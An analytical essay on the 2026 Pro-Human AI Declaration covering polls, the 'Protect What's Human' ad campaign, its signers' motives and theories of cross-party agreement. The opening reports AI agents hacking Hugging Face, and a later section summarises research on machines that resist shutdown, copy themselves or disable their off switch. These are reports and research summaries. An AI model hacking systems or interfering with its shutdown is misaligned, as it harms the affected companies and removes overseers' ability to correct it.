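The autumn polls are also an imperfect check on February opinion. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive later promised to slow development of the most advanced models, so some of the concern that Quinnipiac measured in September was new. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published on 30 March and so closer to FLI's, found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It also found that 81% wanted to rely on AI and a human together to read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate. The wish for human control therefore does not depend on FLI's phrasing.

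### Where the parties agree

The most useful comparison is a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, conducted in late September 2026 using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated human control as extremely or very important, and about the same share said so of protecting workers.

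The parties differed more on the environment, which mattered more to Democrats, and on economic growth and competition with China, which mattered more to Republicans. The declaration covers subjects on which the two parties' voters agree and omits some that divide them. Its first theme is human control, and it does not mention data centers or China. FLI may have planned this, or the New Orleans guests may have avoided arguments. Voters agreed more on goals than on urgency, as 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

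Neither party has a secure advantage on AI, and which party leads depends on the question. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. That distrust makes a cross-party coalition more plausible, because its members do not have to adopt a position that voters already associate with their opponents.

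Voters are less sure who should enforce the rules. Balara reports little agreement on this. In another Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people could choose up to three regulators they trusted. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organization had 21% each. The declaration does not name an overseer, so its popularity does not settle which institution should have the power to stop a product.

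### How much voters care

Two-thirds of Americans wanted more AI regulation in Navigator's October 2026 poll, including 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. Even among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more. But voters can want more regulation without considering the issue when they choose a candidate.

Navigator also asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% picked AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about the same as for crime and taxes. The cost of living led at 61%, followed by jobs and the economy at 44% and health care at 41%.

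Quinnipiac also found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Given the figures above, many of them would presumably still vote for a candidate who opposed guardrails but had a better answer on prices. When FLI published its poll in March, a legislator could safely have ignored an 80% majority because the issue had little effect on votes. By October, ignoring it was riskier, although AI was still a secondary issue.

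### Protect What's Human

FLI began trying to make the issue more important to voters before it ran the poll. On 9 February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin's March press release wrongly dates the launch to "earlier this month", and Dawn repeated the mistake. The New Orleans meeting had ended 12 days before the launch, so FLI had almost certainly planned the campaign before the coalition ratified anything.

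The $8 million figure that news reports often gave for the campaign was a maximum. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that FLI "could spend up to $8 million", starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. The full amount would exceed FLI's total marketing spending for 2025 but would be less than a sixth of what the super PAC Leading the Future held. In North Carolina, FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), or about 11 cents per resident.

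FLI said it chose the states partly because several were considering new AI laws. All five also had a US Senate election in November. As a charity, FLI could not tell people whom to vote for, but it could raise the subject where candidates were paying attention.

The two main ads, "Wisdom" and "Hands", each last 60 seconds and show children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, and carpenters at work. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether children will be able to think for themselves. In the other, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that tools never replaced the people who held them. The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI" (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*).

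Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign and spoke for it at the launch. She and the companies had settled out of court.

The ads present the "race to replace" in terms of work and family and use no AI safety vocabulary. This was sensible, since the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that later endorsed the declaration, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In FLI's own match-ups, protecting children also did better than banning superintelligence. The campaign's online action page, the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*, is blunter than the ads. It accuses large technology companies of racing to build "uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans" and invites visitors to sign up for action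 alerts.

"Regulate AI" is an even broader demand than the declaration's principles. A viewer could agree with it and still support a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Anthony Aguirre was more specific when he told Cardinal & Pine that external safety tests before release were a "bare minimum". He described the ads as a call for people to demand government action.

There is little evidence of whether the ads worked. FLI's announcements and Cardinal & Pine's report cover the spending and the message but not how many viewers remembered the ads, changed their minds or contacted a legislator. According to FLI, large majorities in the five states already supported regulation, so a further rise in support would be a poor test. A better test would be whether AI became a higher priority there than in similar states without the ads.

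The national rise in Navigator's figures is not enough to answer that question. Ten of the fourteen points came after August, at least six months after the launch and after a summer of security breaches. People in all 50 states heard about the breaches, but FLI had begun advertising in only five.

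## Who signed in March 2026, for what reasons and with what reservations

FLI launched the declaration with endorsements from more than 40 organizations and over 100 individuals. The organizations' endorsements carry more weight. The American Federation of Teachers signed as a union, for example, so its officers have to defend the text to its members. The list gives Walter Kim's title, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, but he signed as an individual, and the association is not among the organizations. Glenn Beck and Richard Branson also signed as individuals, without Blaze Media or Virgin Group.

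The table separates the two groups, using the list that the Future of Life Institute displayed in April 2026.

| Camp | Organizations that signed | People who signed without their organization |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Institute for Family Studies; The New Atlantis | Steve Bannon (*War Room*); Glenn Beck (Blaze Media); Ryan Anderson (Ethics and Public Policy Center) |
| Left | Public Citizen; Progressive Democrats of America; Center for Study of Responsive Law | Emma Ruby-Sachs (Ekō) |
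| Labor | American Federation of Teachers; SAG-AFTRA; AFL-CIO Tech Institute | None among the well-known names |
| Faith | Congress of Christian Leaders; G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Walter Kim (National Association of Evangelicals) |
| Parents | Parents RISE!; Blessed Mother Family Foundation; David's Legacy Foundation | Joann Bogard (Parents SOS) |
| Business and philanthropy | Project Liberty Institute; The B Team | Richard Branson (Virgin Group); Mike Kubzansky (Omidyar Network) |

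The April list had about 310 entries for organizations, including more than a dozen repeats. After the first 40 or so, most are consultancies, small software firms and student groups. The individuals include a school bus driver, a twelve-year-old boy and 21 of FLI's own staff and founders. Mustafa Suleyman was not yet on the list. Nobody seems to have proofread it closely. The entry for Kubzansky, who runs a philanthropy, also describes him as an engineering professor at Rice University, a detail that belongs to another signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. The list's length is weak evidence of support, and the coalition's claim to breadth depends on the few dozen organizations and public figures who signed at or near the launch.

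FLI published few of the signers' reasons. Hardin's press release quotes two endorsers, Anthony Aguirre and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and the list of signers includes a comment from one organization. For most of the others, the best evidence is what they told reporters and what they had already said about AI. When a principle matches a signer's earlier complaint, it shows that the declaration addressed one of their concerns, but it doesn't prove that they signed for that reason.

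### Bannon, Beck and the Institute for Family Studies

The launch material has no statement from Bannon, but he had talked about AI a great deal in the preceding months. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, a few days after a conservative conference in December 2025, he dismissed the right's quarrels over Israel as "noise" and called AI "the central issue of our time." He wanted to know whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. The principle "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" addresses that question by requiring democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society and rejecting "unilateral corporate or government decree."

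Bannon's economic complaints also closely match parts of the declaration. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he predicted that the entry-level office and technology jobs people usually hold in their twenties would soon disappear. He accused the "oligarchs" of using fear of China to obtain a $500 billion bailout and to avoid a breakup by Lina Khan, who led antitrust enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. The declaration addresses monopolies under "No AI Monopolies" and rules out bailouts under "No Corporate Welfare".

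Bannon did not get everything he wanted. He often tells reporters that AI data centers are draining aquifers, but the declaration doesn't mention data centers. The Blaze Media article, written by a co-founder of an AI company, calls the water problem "essentially fake" and puts data centers at about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption. Bannon also describes building advanced AI as "summoning the demon". If he means that literally, he would not be reassured by a scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable, which is one of the two conditions for lifting the ban on it.

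A week before the New Orleans meeting, Steve Bannon discussed the White House's internal divisions on *War Room* with a correspondent for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. She counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, led by Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it. Bannon's listeners could therefore oppose the AI companies without seeing themselves as Trump's opponents.

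Beck had a narrower demand, which he had already drafted as a constitutional amendment. Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) describes the proposal, the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood", which appeared four weeks before the New Orleans meeting. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, civil rights, constitutional protections, and the ability to sue or be sued. People could still use AI in business, science and defense. Beck argues that AI companies will campaign for AI civil rights because nobody could then shut their systems down, and that a machine with rights could eventually vote.

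The declaration's "No AI Personhood" principle gave Beck the main part of what he sought in his proposed amendment, although a statement of principles lacks an amendment's legal force. The declaration also goes further than Beck by telling developers not to build systems that would deserve personhood, while his amendment would only deny such systems legal status. His text refers to corporations as "human-created legal persons" and leaves their status unchanged. Ralph Nader has spent decades attacking corporate personhood, but the declaration doesn't mention it, so it gave the two men no reason to disagree on that issue.

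Beck knew FLI's case before he signed. He had been warning about AI for years and had hosted Max Tegmark on his program, as Blaze Media's *MIT professor’s 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* records.

Toscano's statement for the Institute for Family Studies is the fullest from the right. He said the principles would make AI serve families, American workers and "the common good". He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and the preamble's "influential fringe" presumably refers to them. That is a harsh charge for a conservative think tank to make against a Republican administration. The institute's concerns appear most clearly in "Defense of Family and Community Bonds", "Child Protection" and "Right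 to Grow". Its support is unsurprising, since FLI had also funded the institute's work on the same subject.

Several other conservatives signed, including Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California, and The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society that FLI's faith liaison, Brian Boyd, advises. Joe Allen, who signed with Humans First, told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites" (*Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*).

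Allen's position is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which expresses hope for AI tools that bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". He told NBC that AI was "a fundamentally anti-human technology", and in his interview with Nguyen he compared it to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party. He can support nearly all of the 33 principles as restraints on a technology he would rather not have at all, but he and the techno-optimists want different futures.

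### Nader, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats

Public Citizen had the most detailed program of any signer on the left. After the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, by Beller, Branch and colleagues, listed 15 things the organization wanted from Congress. The declaration covers only some of them.

| What Public Citizen wanted | Nearest principle in the declaration |
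|---|---|
| Product liability for AI systems | Developer Liability |
| Labels on all AI-generated content | Bot-or-Not Labeling |
| Protection of children and other vulnerable people from exploitative design | Child Protection |
| Independent audits | Independent Safety Standards |
| Stronger antitrust enforcement | No AI Monopolies, which doesn't mention enforcement |
| Protection against biased software in housing and hiring | None |
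| A right to bargain collectively over automation | None |
| Human control of autonomous weapons | Only the general principles on human control |
| Energy regulation of data centers | None |

Public Citizen had also promoted state bills requiring chatbots to disclose what they are, so that nobody would mistake one for a doctor. The declaration's "No Deceptive Identity" provision, which requires AI to identify itself as "not a professional", is almost the same. The group's experience was mainly at the state level. According to Beller and colleagues, it had worked with legislators in more than 40 states on election deepfakes (faked images or recordings of candidates), and 28 had passed laws.

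Federal preemption of state laws matters a great deal to Public Citizen. When the White House released a national AI framework in March 2026, co-president Robert Weissman said in a Public Citizen statement that it was "a hollow document" whose only binding provision would override state laws. Weissman and his co-president, Lisa Gilbert, had also personally endorsed the declaration. But the declaration takes no position on preemption, so signing it did not commit anyone else to help Public Citizen fight preemption.

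Nader is listed with the Center for Study of Responsive Law, one of three signing organizations he founded. The others are Public Citizen and Essential Information. The launch material doesn't include a statement from him, but his radio program shows what interested him. In February 2026, he and J.B. Branch, who leads Public Citizen's work on AI, discussed the industries AI was disrupting, according to show notes reposted in *A.I. Accountability* (markmgiese, 2026). Branch had testified to a House committee two months earlier, and the written testimony cites Public Citizen's work on chatbots, election deepfakes, military AI and data centers (Branch, 2025).

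Another program, described in KPFA's *The Ralph Nader Radio Hour*, covered the local backlash against data centers, so Nader and Bannon had both given attention to an issue that the declaration leaves out.

Alan Minsky heads the Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president as a Democrat in 2016. Explaining his reasons to Nguyen after the launch, Minsky accused Sam Altman and Elon Musk of a "flippant manner" toward the psychological decline of people who live more and more online, the unequal distribution of wealth, and the idea that protection must come before profit. He said they no longer "even blink" at a threat to humanity's existence. The declaration's second and third themes cover most of these concerns, though "Shared Prosperity" contains no redistribution policy.

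Minsky was too optimistic when he told Nguyen that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. Dawn was already reporting fierce criticism of FLI from the White House, and companies whose executives could face criminal penalties were bound to object.

### The unions and the AFL-CIO correction

Randi Weingarten joined the coalition partly for tactical reasons. She told Nguyen it was a "key demanding coalition", an alliance of political opponents that could coordinate its efforts. Her union, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), might have pursued child safety by itself, but it could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. She expected lawmakers to get nervous if other unions, churches and some conservatives joined it.

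Weingarten has been friendlier to AI than the preamble. After one of Chuck Schumer's Senate forums, she called for "both innovation and commonsense safeguards", according to *AFT's Weingarten Calls for AI Guardrails, Smart Regulation*, from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate founded an academy to train teachers in AI, in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Education International's *United States* (2025) quotes her saying that educators had to make sure AI served students and society, "not the other way around". Eight months later, the declaration's preamble said in almost the same words that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse."

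The three companies put $23 million into the academy, according to a New Yorker article that Weingarten quotes in her essay *The Race Around AI*. FLI refuses such money and kept the large AI developers out of the New Orleans meeting, yet its best-known labor partner was running a training program with them. Weingarten defended the academy in the essay, which she wrote after the declaration came out. She did not call for a ban, writing that AI was "here to stay" and that she owed it to her members to make them "coaches in the game, not spectators on the sidelines".

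Her worries about schools fit the text well. "Avoiding Enfeeblement" addresses her observation that the more people rely on AI, the less they think, and "Right to Grow" covers children who miss experiences they need to develop. But no principle specifically addresses her demand for teachers, not robots, in front of classrooms. A school district could replace a teacher with software and comply with all 33 principles, provided the software was safe, identified itself as a machine and had democratic support.

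By late May 2026, the AFT wanted more than the declaration offered. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Weingarten called for broad cuts to students' use of digital technology, less than a year after the union sought a "seat at the table" with tech companies. The union has 1.8 million members, many of whom see the effects of classroom technology every day.

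SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, signed as an organization, and its general counsel and about a dozen of its actors and board members signed individually. (Nguyen calls it the "Screen Writers Guild", but the screenwriters' union is the Writers Guild of America, which was not on the April list.) The launch material contains no statement from SAG-AFTRA, but its members went on strike for nearly four months in 2023, partly over studios' use of digital replicas, computer-made copies of an actor's face or voice. The contract that ended the strike required consent and payment for many such uses. The declaration has no equivalent. Its "Data Rights and Privacy" provision comes closest, because a face or voice could count as personal data that an actor may delete from a training set, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a fee.

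The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the declaration, but the AFL-CIO, a separate entity, did not. Nguyen's article originally named the AFL-CIO as a signatory, based on information from FLI, and The Verge then published a correction. The mistake made the coalition look much larger, because the AFL-CIO's unions have roughly 15 million members, while the institute works on technology policy and does not bargain on workers' behalf. The AFT and SAG-AFTRA belong to the AFL-CIO, but they could commit only themselves.

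The institute attached conditions of its own on the day of the launch. Its supplemental statement, on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, holds that work "must be central to any policy debate around AI". The principles themselves use the word "work" only once. The statement also calls on federal, state and local leaders to pursue eight policies:

- stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining
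- limits on harmful uses of AI at work
- protection of copyright and other intellectual property
- training designed around workers
- a voice for workers in AI research and development
- transparency and accountability in how AI is used
- good practice in the AI that governments buy
- protection of civil rights and democratic integrity

Transparency and accountability are the only items the declaration clearly covers. "Liberty" covers part of the last item, but a clause on free speech and religion would do little to help a worker rejected by a biased hiring program.

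In its other reservation, the institute wrote that "we do not concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable". The preamble presents a choice between AI that replaces people and AI that helps them, but a union may sometimes want neither. Nurses, for instance, might decide their ward is better off without the system the hospital has bought. The first principle allows for this, since it lets humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. But it doesn't specify which humans, and in most American workplaces the employer would decide. Collective bargaining would give the nurses a say, so the institute sees its absence from the principles as more than a missing detail.

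The institute and FLI also differ over what AI can do. The institute stresses the technology's limitations and denies that it replaces the knowledge and hands-on experience many jobs require. FLI wants a ban on superintelligence because it expects machines to overcome most of those limitations. Employers who exaggerate what AI can do and AI that really can do everything both threaten workers, but they call for different remedies. "Capability Honesty" helps with the exaggeration, and the superintelligence clause helps with AI that can do everything.

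### Faith leaders and parents

Johnnie Moore signed both in his own name and through the Congress of Christian Leaders, which he heads. The launch material has no new statement from him or from Kim, so their October 2025 comments on superintelligence remain the best guide to their reasons. Moore had called building superintelligence immoral, and the declaration calls for a prohibition, though one that could end. Kim had objected to a race without moral limits. The declaration's "Independent Safety Standards" and "Independent Oversight" would meet that objection even if Congress never passed a ban.

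The G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed as an organization, and Marianna Richardson, who wrote its account of the New Orleans meeting, signed personally. The account describes what the participants discussed but doesn't state the association's reasons for endorsing the declaration. Two principles mention religion. "Defense of Family and Community Bonds" lists faith communities among the relationships AI should not supplant, and "Liberty" protects religious practice.

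By April the list also had at least seven rabbis, a Catholic priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, two Catholic sisters and a Buddhist initiative on AI. These signatories widened the faith camp beyond the evangelicals featured in the press release. Nearly all of the clergy signed as individuals, and a rabbi's signature does not commit a congregation, just as Kim's does not commit the denominations in his association.

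The parents' groups had a more direct reason to care about liability. Megan Garcia and her Blessed Mother Family Foundation both signed. Her lawsuit over her son's suicide concerned a chatbot, and "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing" would require companies to test chatbots for the danger she alleged. Maurine Molak signed with David's Legacy Foundation, named for a son who killed himself after online bullying. Joann Bogard wrote in her biography for the event page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that her 15-year-old son Mason died in 2019 after a social media "choking challenge". She campaigns for laws requiring technology companies to design safe AI products from the start.

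Molak and Bogard lost their children to harms that came through social networks and messages, before chatbots were in wide use. They learned from that earlier fight that the law had let companies release products first and deal with the damage later, and they applied this lesson to AI. In response to this concern, "Developer Liability" calls for criminal penalties for some executives and for time limits on lawsuits that account for harms "emerging over time". A parent who finds out years later what an app did to a child would need the longer time limit. These signers published no reservations beside their names.

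### Researchers, Rice, Branson and Project Liberty

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had explained their positions on AI risk long before the declaration, and the launch material quotes neither of them. Bengio worries about systems that try to preserve themselves, and the declaration's "No Reckless Architectures" provision would forbid designs that can resist shutdown or copy themselves.

Russell has studied the problem behind the off-switch principle mathematically with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another signer, and two colleagues. In their model, a machine can act, disable its own off switch, or wait and let a person decide whether to turn it off. A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, because being turned off can only stop it from achieving that goal. If the machine is unsure what the person wants, the person's decision gives it useful information, so it does better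 by leaving the switch alone. This result depends on the person being fairly rational. It suggests that a very capable system would need both the shutdown mechanism the principle requires and a reason not to interfere with it.

Daron Acemoglu signed with different concerns. In the 2023 book *Power and Progress*, he and Simon Johnson argued that new technology benefits workers broadly only when they have enough power to claim a share and when companies use it to create new tasks as well as automate old ones. He has criticized automation that replaces people while barely improving productivity. The declaration's "Shared Prosperity" and "Genuine Value Creation" sections closely match these views. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, which is far from a forecast that machines will do every job. He can support the superintelligence clause as a precaution,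 but his main argument for steering AI doesn't depend on it. David Autor, an MIT economist who studies inequality and work, also signed.

A few people at AI companies had also signed by April, including two engineers at Meta, a research scientist at Google and a research engineer at Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, and their employers are not listed among the signing organizations.

The launch material doesn't include Susan Rice's reason for signing. She had signed the October statement on superintelligence, and the list identifies her by her national security work for Obama. The preamble lists national security among the things at risk, and the principle closest to that concern is the ban on AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction. It is unknown whether either persuaded her.

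The launch material has no statement from Richard Branson either, though he had signed FLI's 2024 appeal with The Elders on threats to humanity and its 2025 statement. The B Team, a business group he co-founded, endorsed the declaration as an organization and had sent its head of strategy to New Orleans. Virgin Group has not taken a position on the list, so Branson's signature doesn't show how his companies will use AI.

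The only comment printed beside an organization's name came from the Project Liberty Institute. It signed the declaration "in strong support of its animating vision" of AI that empowers people instead of replacing them, and looked forward to working with the other signers. But it wanted more detail on liability and on how to keep AI markets competitive before the principles became policy.

The declaration does leave both of the gaps Project Liberty identified. "Developer Liability" makes developers and deployers responsible for defects but doesn't specify how to divide liability between them. If a bank adapts another company's model and the system wrongly rejects loans, a court would need to know which of the two caused the fault and whether each is liable for the whole loss. On competition, the declaration calls only for avoiding AI monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation.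 A regulator could try to do that by blocking mergers, making large companies share computing power or data, or requiring them to let users move their data to a competitor. Project Liberty did not choose among these options, so its reservation points out unfinished work without making a counterproposal.

### Organizations that came to New Orleans but are not on the list

About 30 of the outside organizations on the New Orleans guest list had endorsed the declaration by April. They include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Progressive Democrats of America, Common Cause, the Center for Humane Technology and Project Liberty. Worldview Studio, which helped run the meeting, also endorsed the declaration.

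In other cases only individuals signed. Four people from the Center for AI Safety signed, as did Kubzansky and two colleagues at the Omidyar Network, but neither organization is on the list. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed, but its president, Nate Soares, is not listed. Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, also signed.

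Several organizations that sent guests do not appear at all, either by name or through the people who attended:

- the Heritage Foundation
- the American Civil Liberties Union
- the Electronic Privacy Information Center
- the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints
- the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank
- ParentsTogether, a parents' media and advocacy group
- the Institute for Law and AI

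None of this shows that they refused. Ekō ran a public petition for the declaration, yet only its director was on the April list. Many nonprofits need board approval to sign anything, and some avoid joint statements as a policy. Their attendees may also not have had the authority to commit them. The Latter-day Saint church sent its AI governance lead, who works on how the church uses AI in its own products, and it would be odd for that person to decide the church's public position. Some may also have signed after April.

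Heritage's absence affects how the right was represented. Two of the four guests from conservative institutions worked there. Allen signed with Humans First, and Daniel Bring, an editor at the journal American Affairs, signed for himself. The Institute for Family Studies may also have had someone at the meeting, because the surviving guest list breaks off just before Toscano's name would appear. Bannon and Beck are not on the list, and their names would have come well before that point.

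## Why opposed camps could sign one text

The signers had different reasons for supporting the declaration, and several wanted things it leaves out. At least five explanations for their agreement are plausible:

- The camps shared an opponent in the AI companies.
- FLI described the danger as human replacement instead of extinction.
- The list was long enough for each camp to find its own concern in it.
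- The wording was general enough to postpone disputes.
- FLI chose and convened the participants, and paid some of them.

All five could be true at once, but each leads one to expect something different, so the evidence can count against some of them.

### A shared opponent

If dislike of the AI companies held the coalition together, we would expect its members to complain more about the companies than about the technology, and people with industry ties to stay away.

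The opposed camps had compatible complaints about the tech industry. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre calling the movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley and warning that AI would concentrate power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Alan Minsky told Nguyen that Altman and Musk had "utter contempt for the average person's welfare", and Bannon talks about "oligarchs" in much the same tone. The principles put nearly all their duties on companies and their products and very few on the government, which was prudent because the coalition included both supporters and opponents of President Trump.

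The ties to industry fit less well. The American Federation of Teachers runs a training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed. The camps also dislike different companies. Joe Allen told Nguyen that people saw Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, as the "based" AI (a compliment on the online right) and Anthropic as the "woke" one. Allen thought the distinction meaningless, but the declaration names no company, and a text against either one alone would probably have lost one side.

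A shared opponent also explains the Senate vote of July 2025, when the groups only had to stop something, better than it explains a declaration of what they want. The hostility was not new either, since FLI had already attacked "unelected tech leaders" in its 2023 pause letter, which no union signed.

### Replacement instead of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it with hundreds of scientists. The heads of AI companies could thus acknowledge the danger of extinction, but a union or a congregation had no obvious part in preventing it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does not use the word "extinction". Its preamble instead describes machines taking over the roles of particular people, so a teacher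 or a parent can see what they would lose.

If this framing mattered, people unmoved by warnings of extinction should respond to warnings about work and family. The best evidence comes from the Seismic Foundation, one of the declaration's endorsers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

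Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, and children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. The last seems the most useful here, because most people can draw on their own experience of work or childhood, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

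The test measured relative appeal, so one theme had to come last even if it persuaded many people. The same paper cites polls in which around 60% of the public said they worried about losing control of AI. The researchers measured what respondents found compelling but did not check whether anyone then signed a petition. Their focus groups also give some reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

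Seismic had also run a larger survey in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the Seismic Foundation presented the results as evidence that people expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The survey also gives some support to the idea of a shared opponent, because 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* presents Seismic's ranking, which puts existential risk below jobs and relationships, as a ranking of public concerns. But the message test measured what moves people, not what they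 believe could happen.

FLI's history complicates the framing explanation. The 2023 pause letter had already raised the question of whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but the theme of replacement did not bring in the unions then. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence mentioned extinction in its preface, and Bannon, Beck and Rice signed it anyway, so the frame may not have mattered much to famous individuals. It may have mattered more to organizations, which joined only in 2026, but by then FLI had also hired a labor organizer and added principles on work. Nobody can separate the effect of the frame from that of those changes.

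FLI still raised extinction elsewhere. In its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, a call for grant applications that closed in February 2026, FLI asks under the heading "Replacement / Extinction" how religious communities should respond to both loss of control and the possible end of humanity. Believers who think people have a God-given place in the world probably see the two dangers as more closely related than a trade union does.

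### A list with something for everyone

The declaration makes 33 demands, up from one in the 2025 statement. Perhaps the camps signed because each got something it wanted, much as legislators trade votes on each other's projects. Beck could cite the demand to ban AI personhood, and bereaved parents could cite the demand to test chatbots. Unions and parents' groups also joined when the list of demands grew, which fits this explanation.

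But a longer list also gives people more to object to. Nguyen put approval of the least popular position at 94%. If all 33 principles had exactly that much support, and objections to them were independent, about 13% of guests (0.94 to the 33rd power) would have approved of everything. The real share was surely much higher, because the other principles were more popular and objections tend to come from the same few people. Still, a long list needs signers who will tolerate items they dislike, and FLI made that easier by asking them to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles.

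The declaration's contents don't look much like a trade, either. In a trade, each camp would get its main demand and accept some unwelcome ones in return. Labor did not get collective bargaining, Public Citizen did not get rules on biased software, and Bannon and Nader got nothing on data centers. The demands that survived were mostly ones that no other camp strongly opposed. The list gave nearly everyone a reason to sign, apparently by leaving out demands that would have required another camp to give something up.

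### Agreement without shared reasons

If general wording helped the camps agree, it should be most common where they disagree most. The economic theme fits this prediction, since only one of its six principles is concrete enough for an inspector to check. But general wording cannot explain agreement on the whole text, because over half of the principles are fairly specific and some, such as criminal penalties for executives, are normally contentious. Two theories from law and philosophy help explain how people can agree on specific rules while disagreeing about almost all the reasons for them.

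In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and disagree about the foundations of law and morality, cope by making "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation for it, and leave the deeper principle open. Outside courts, people can likewise support the same law to protect endangered species because they believe in a duty to nature, worry about the stability of ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

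Sunstein also used the term for the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but people are divided on abortion. In a further type, between these two, people may agree that government must not discriminate by race even though they share no theory of equality and don't agree on affirmative action. He was most interested in agreement on particular outcomes, because a court has to reach an outcome.

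John Rawls, the American political philosopher, asked how a free society could remain just and stable from one generation to the next when its citizens will always hold different religious, moral and philosophical doctrines. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different doctrines accept the same political conception of justice, each for moral reasons found within their own doctrine. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics who accept it on the basis of natural law and secular humanists who accept it on other grounds. The consensus covers the society's basic constitutional principles but not every law.

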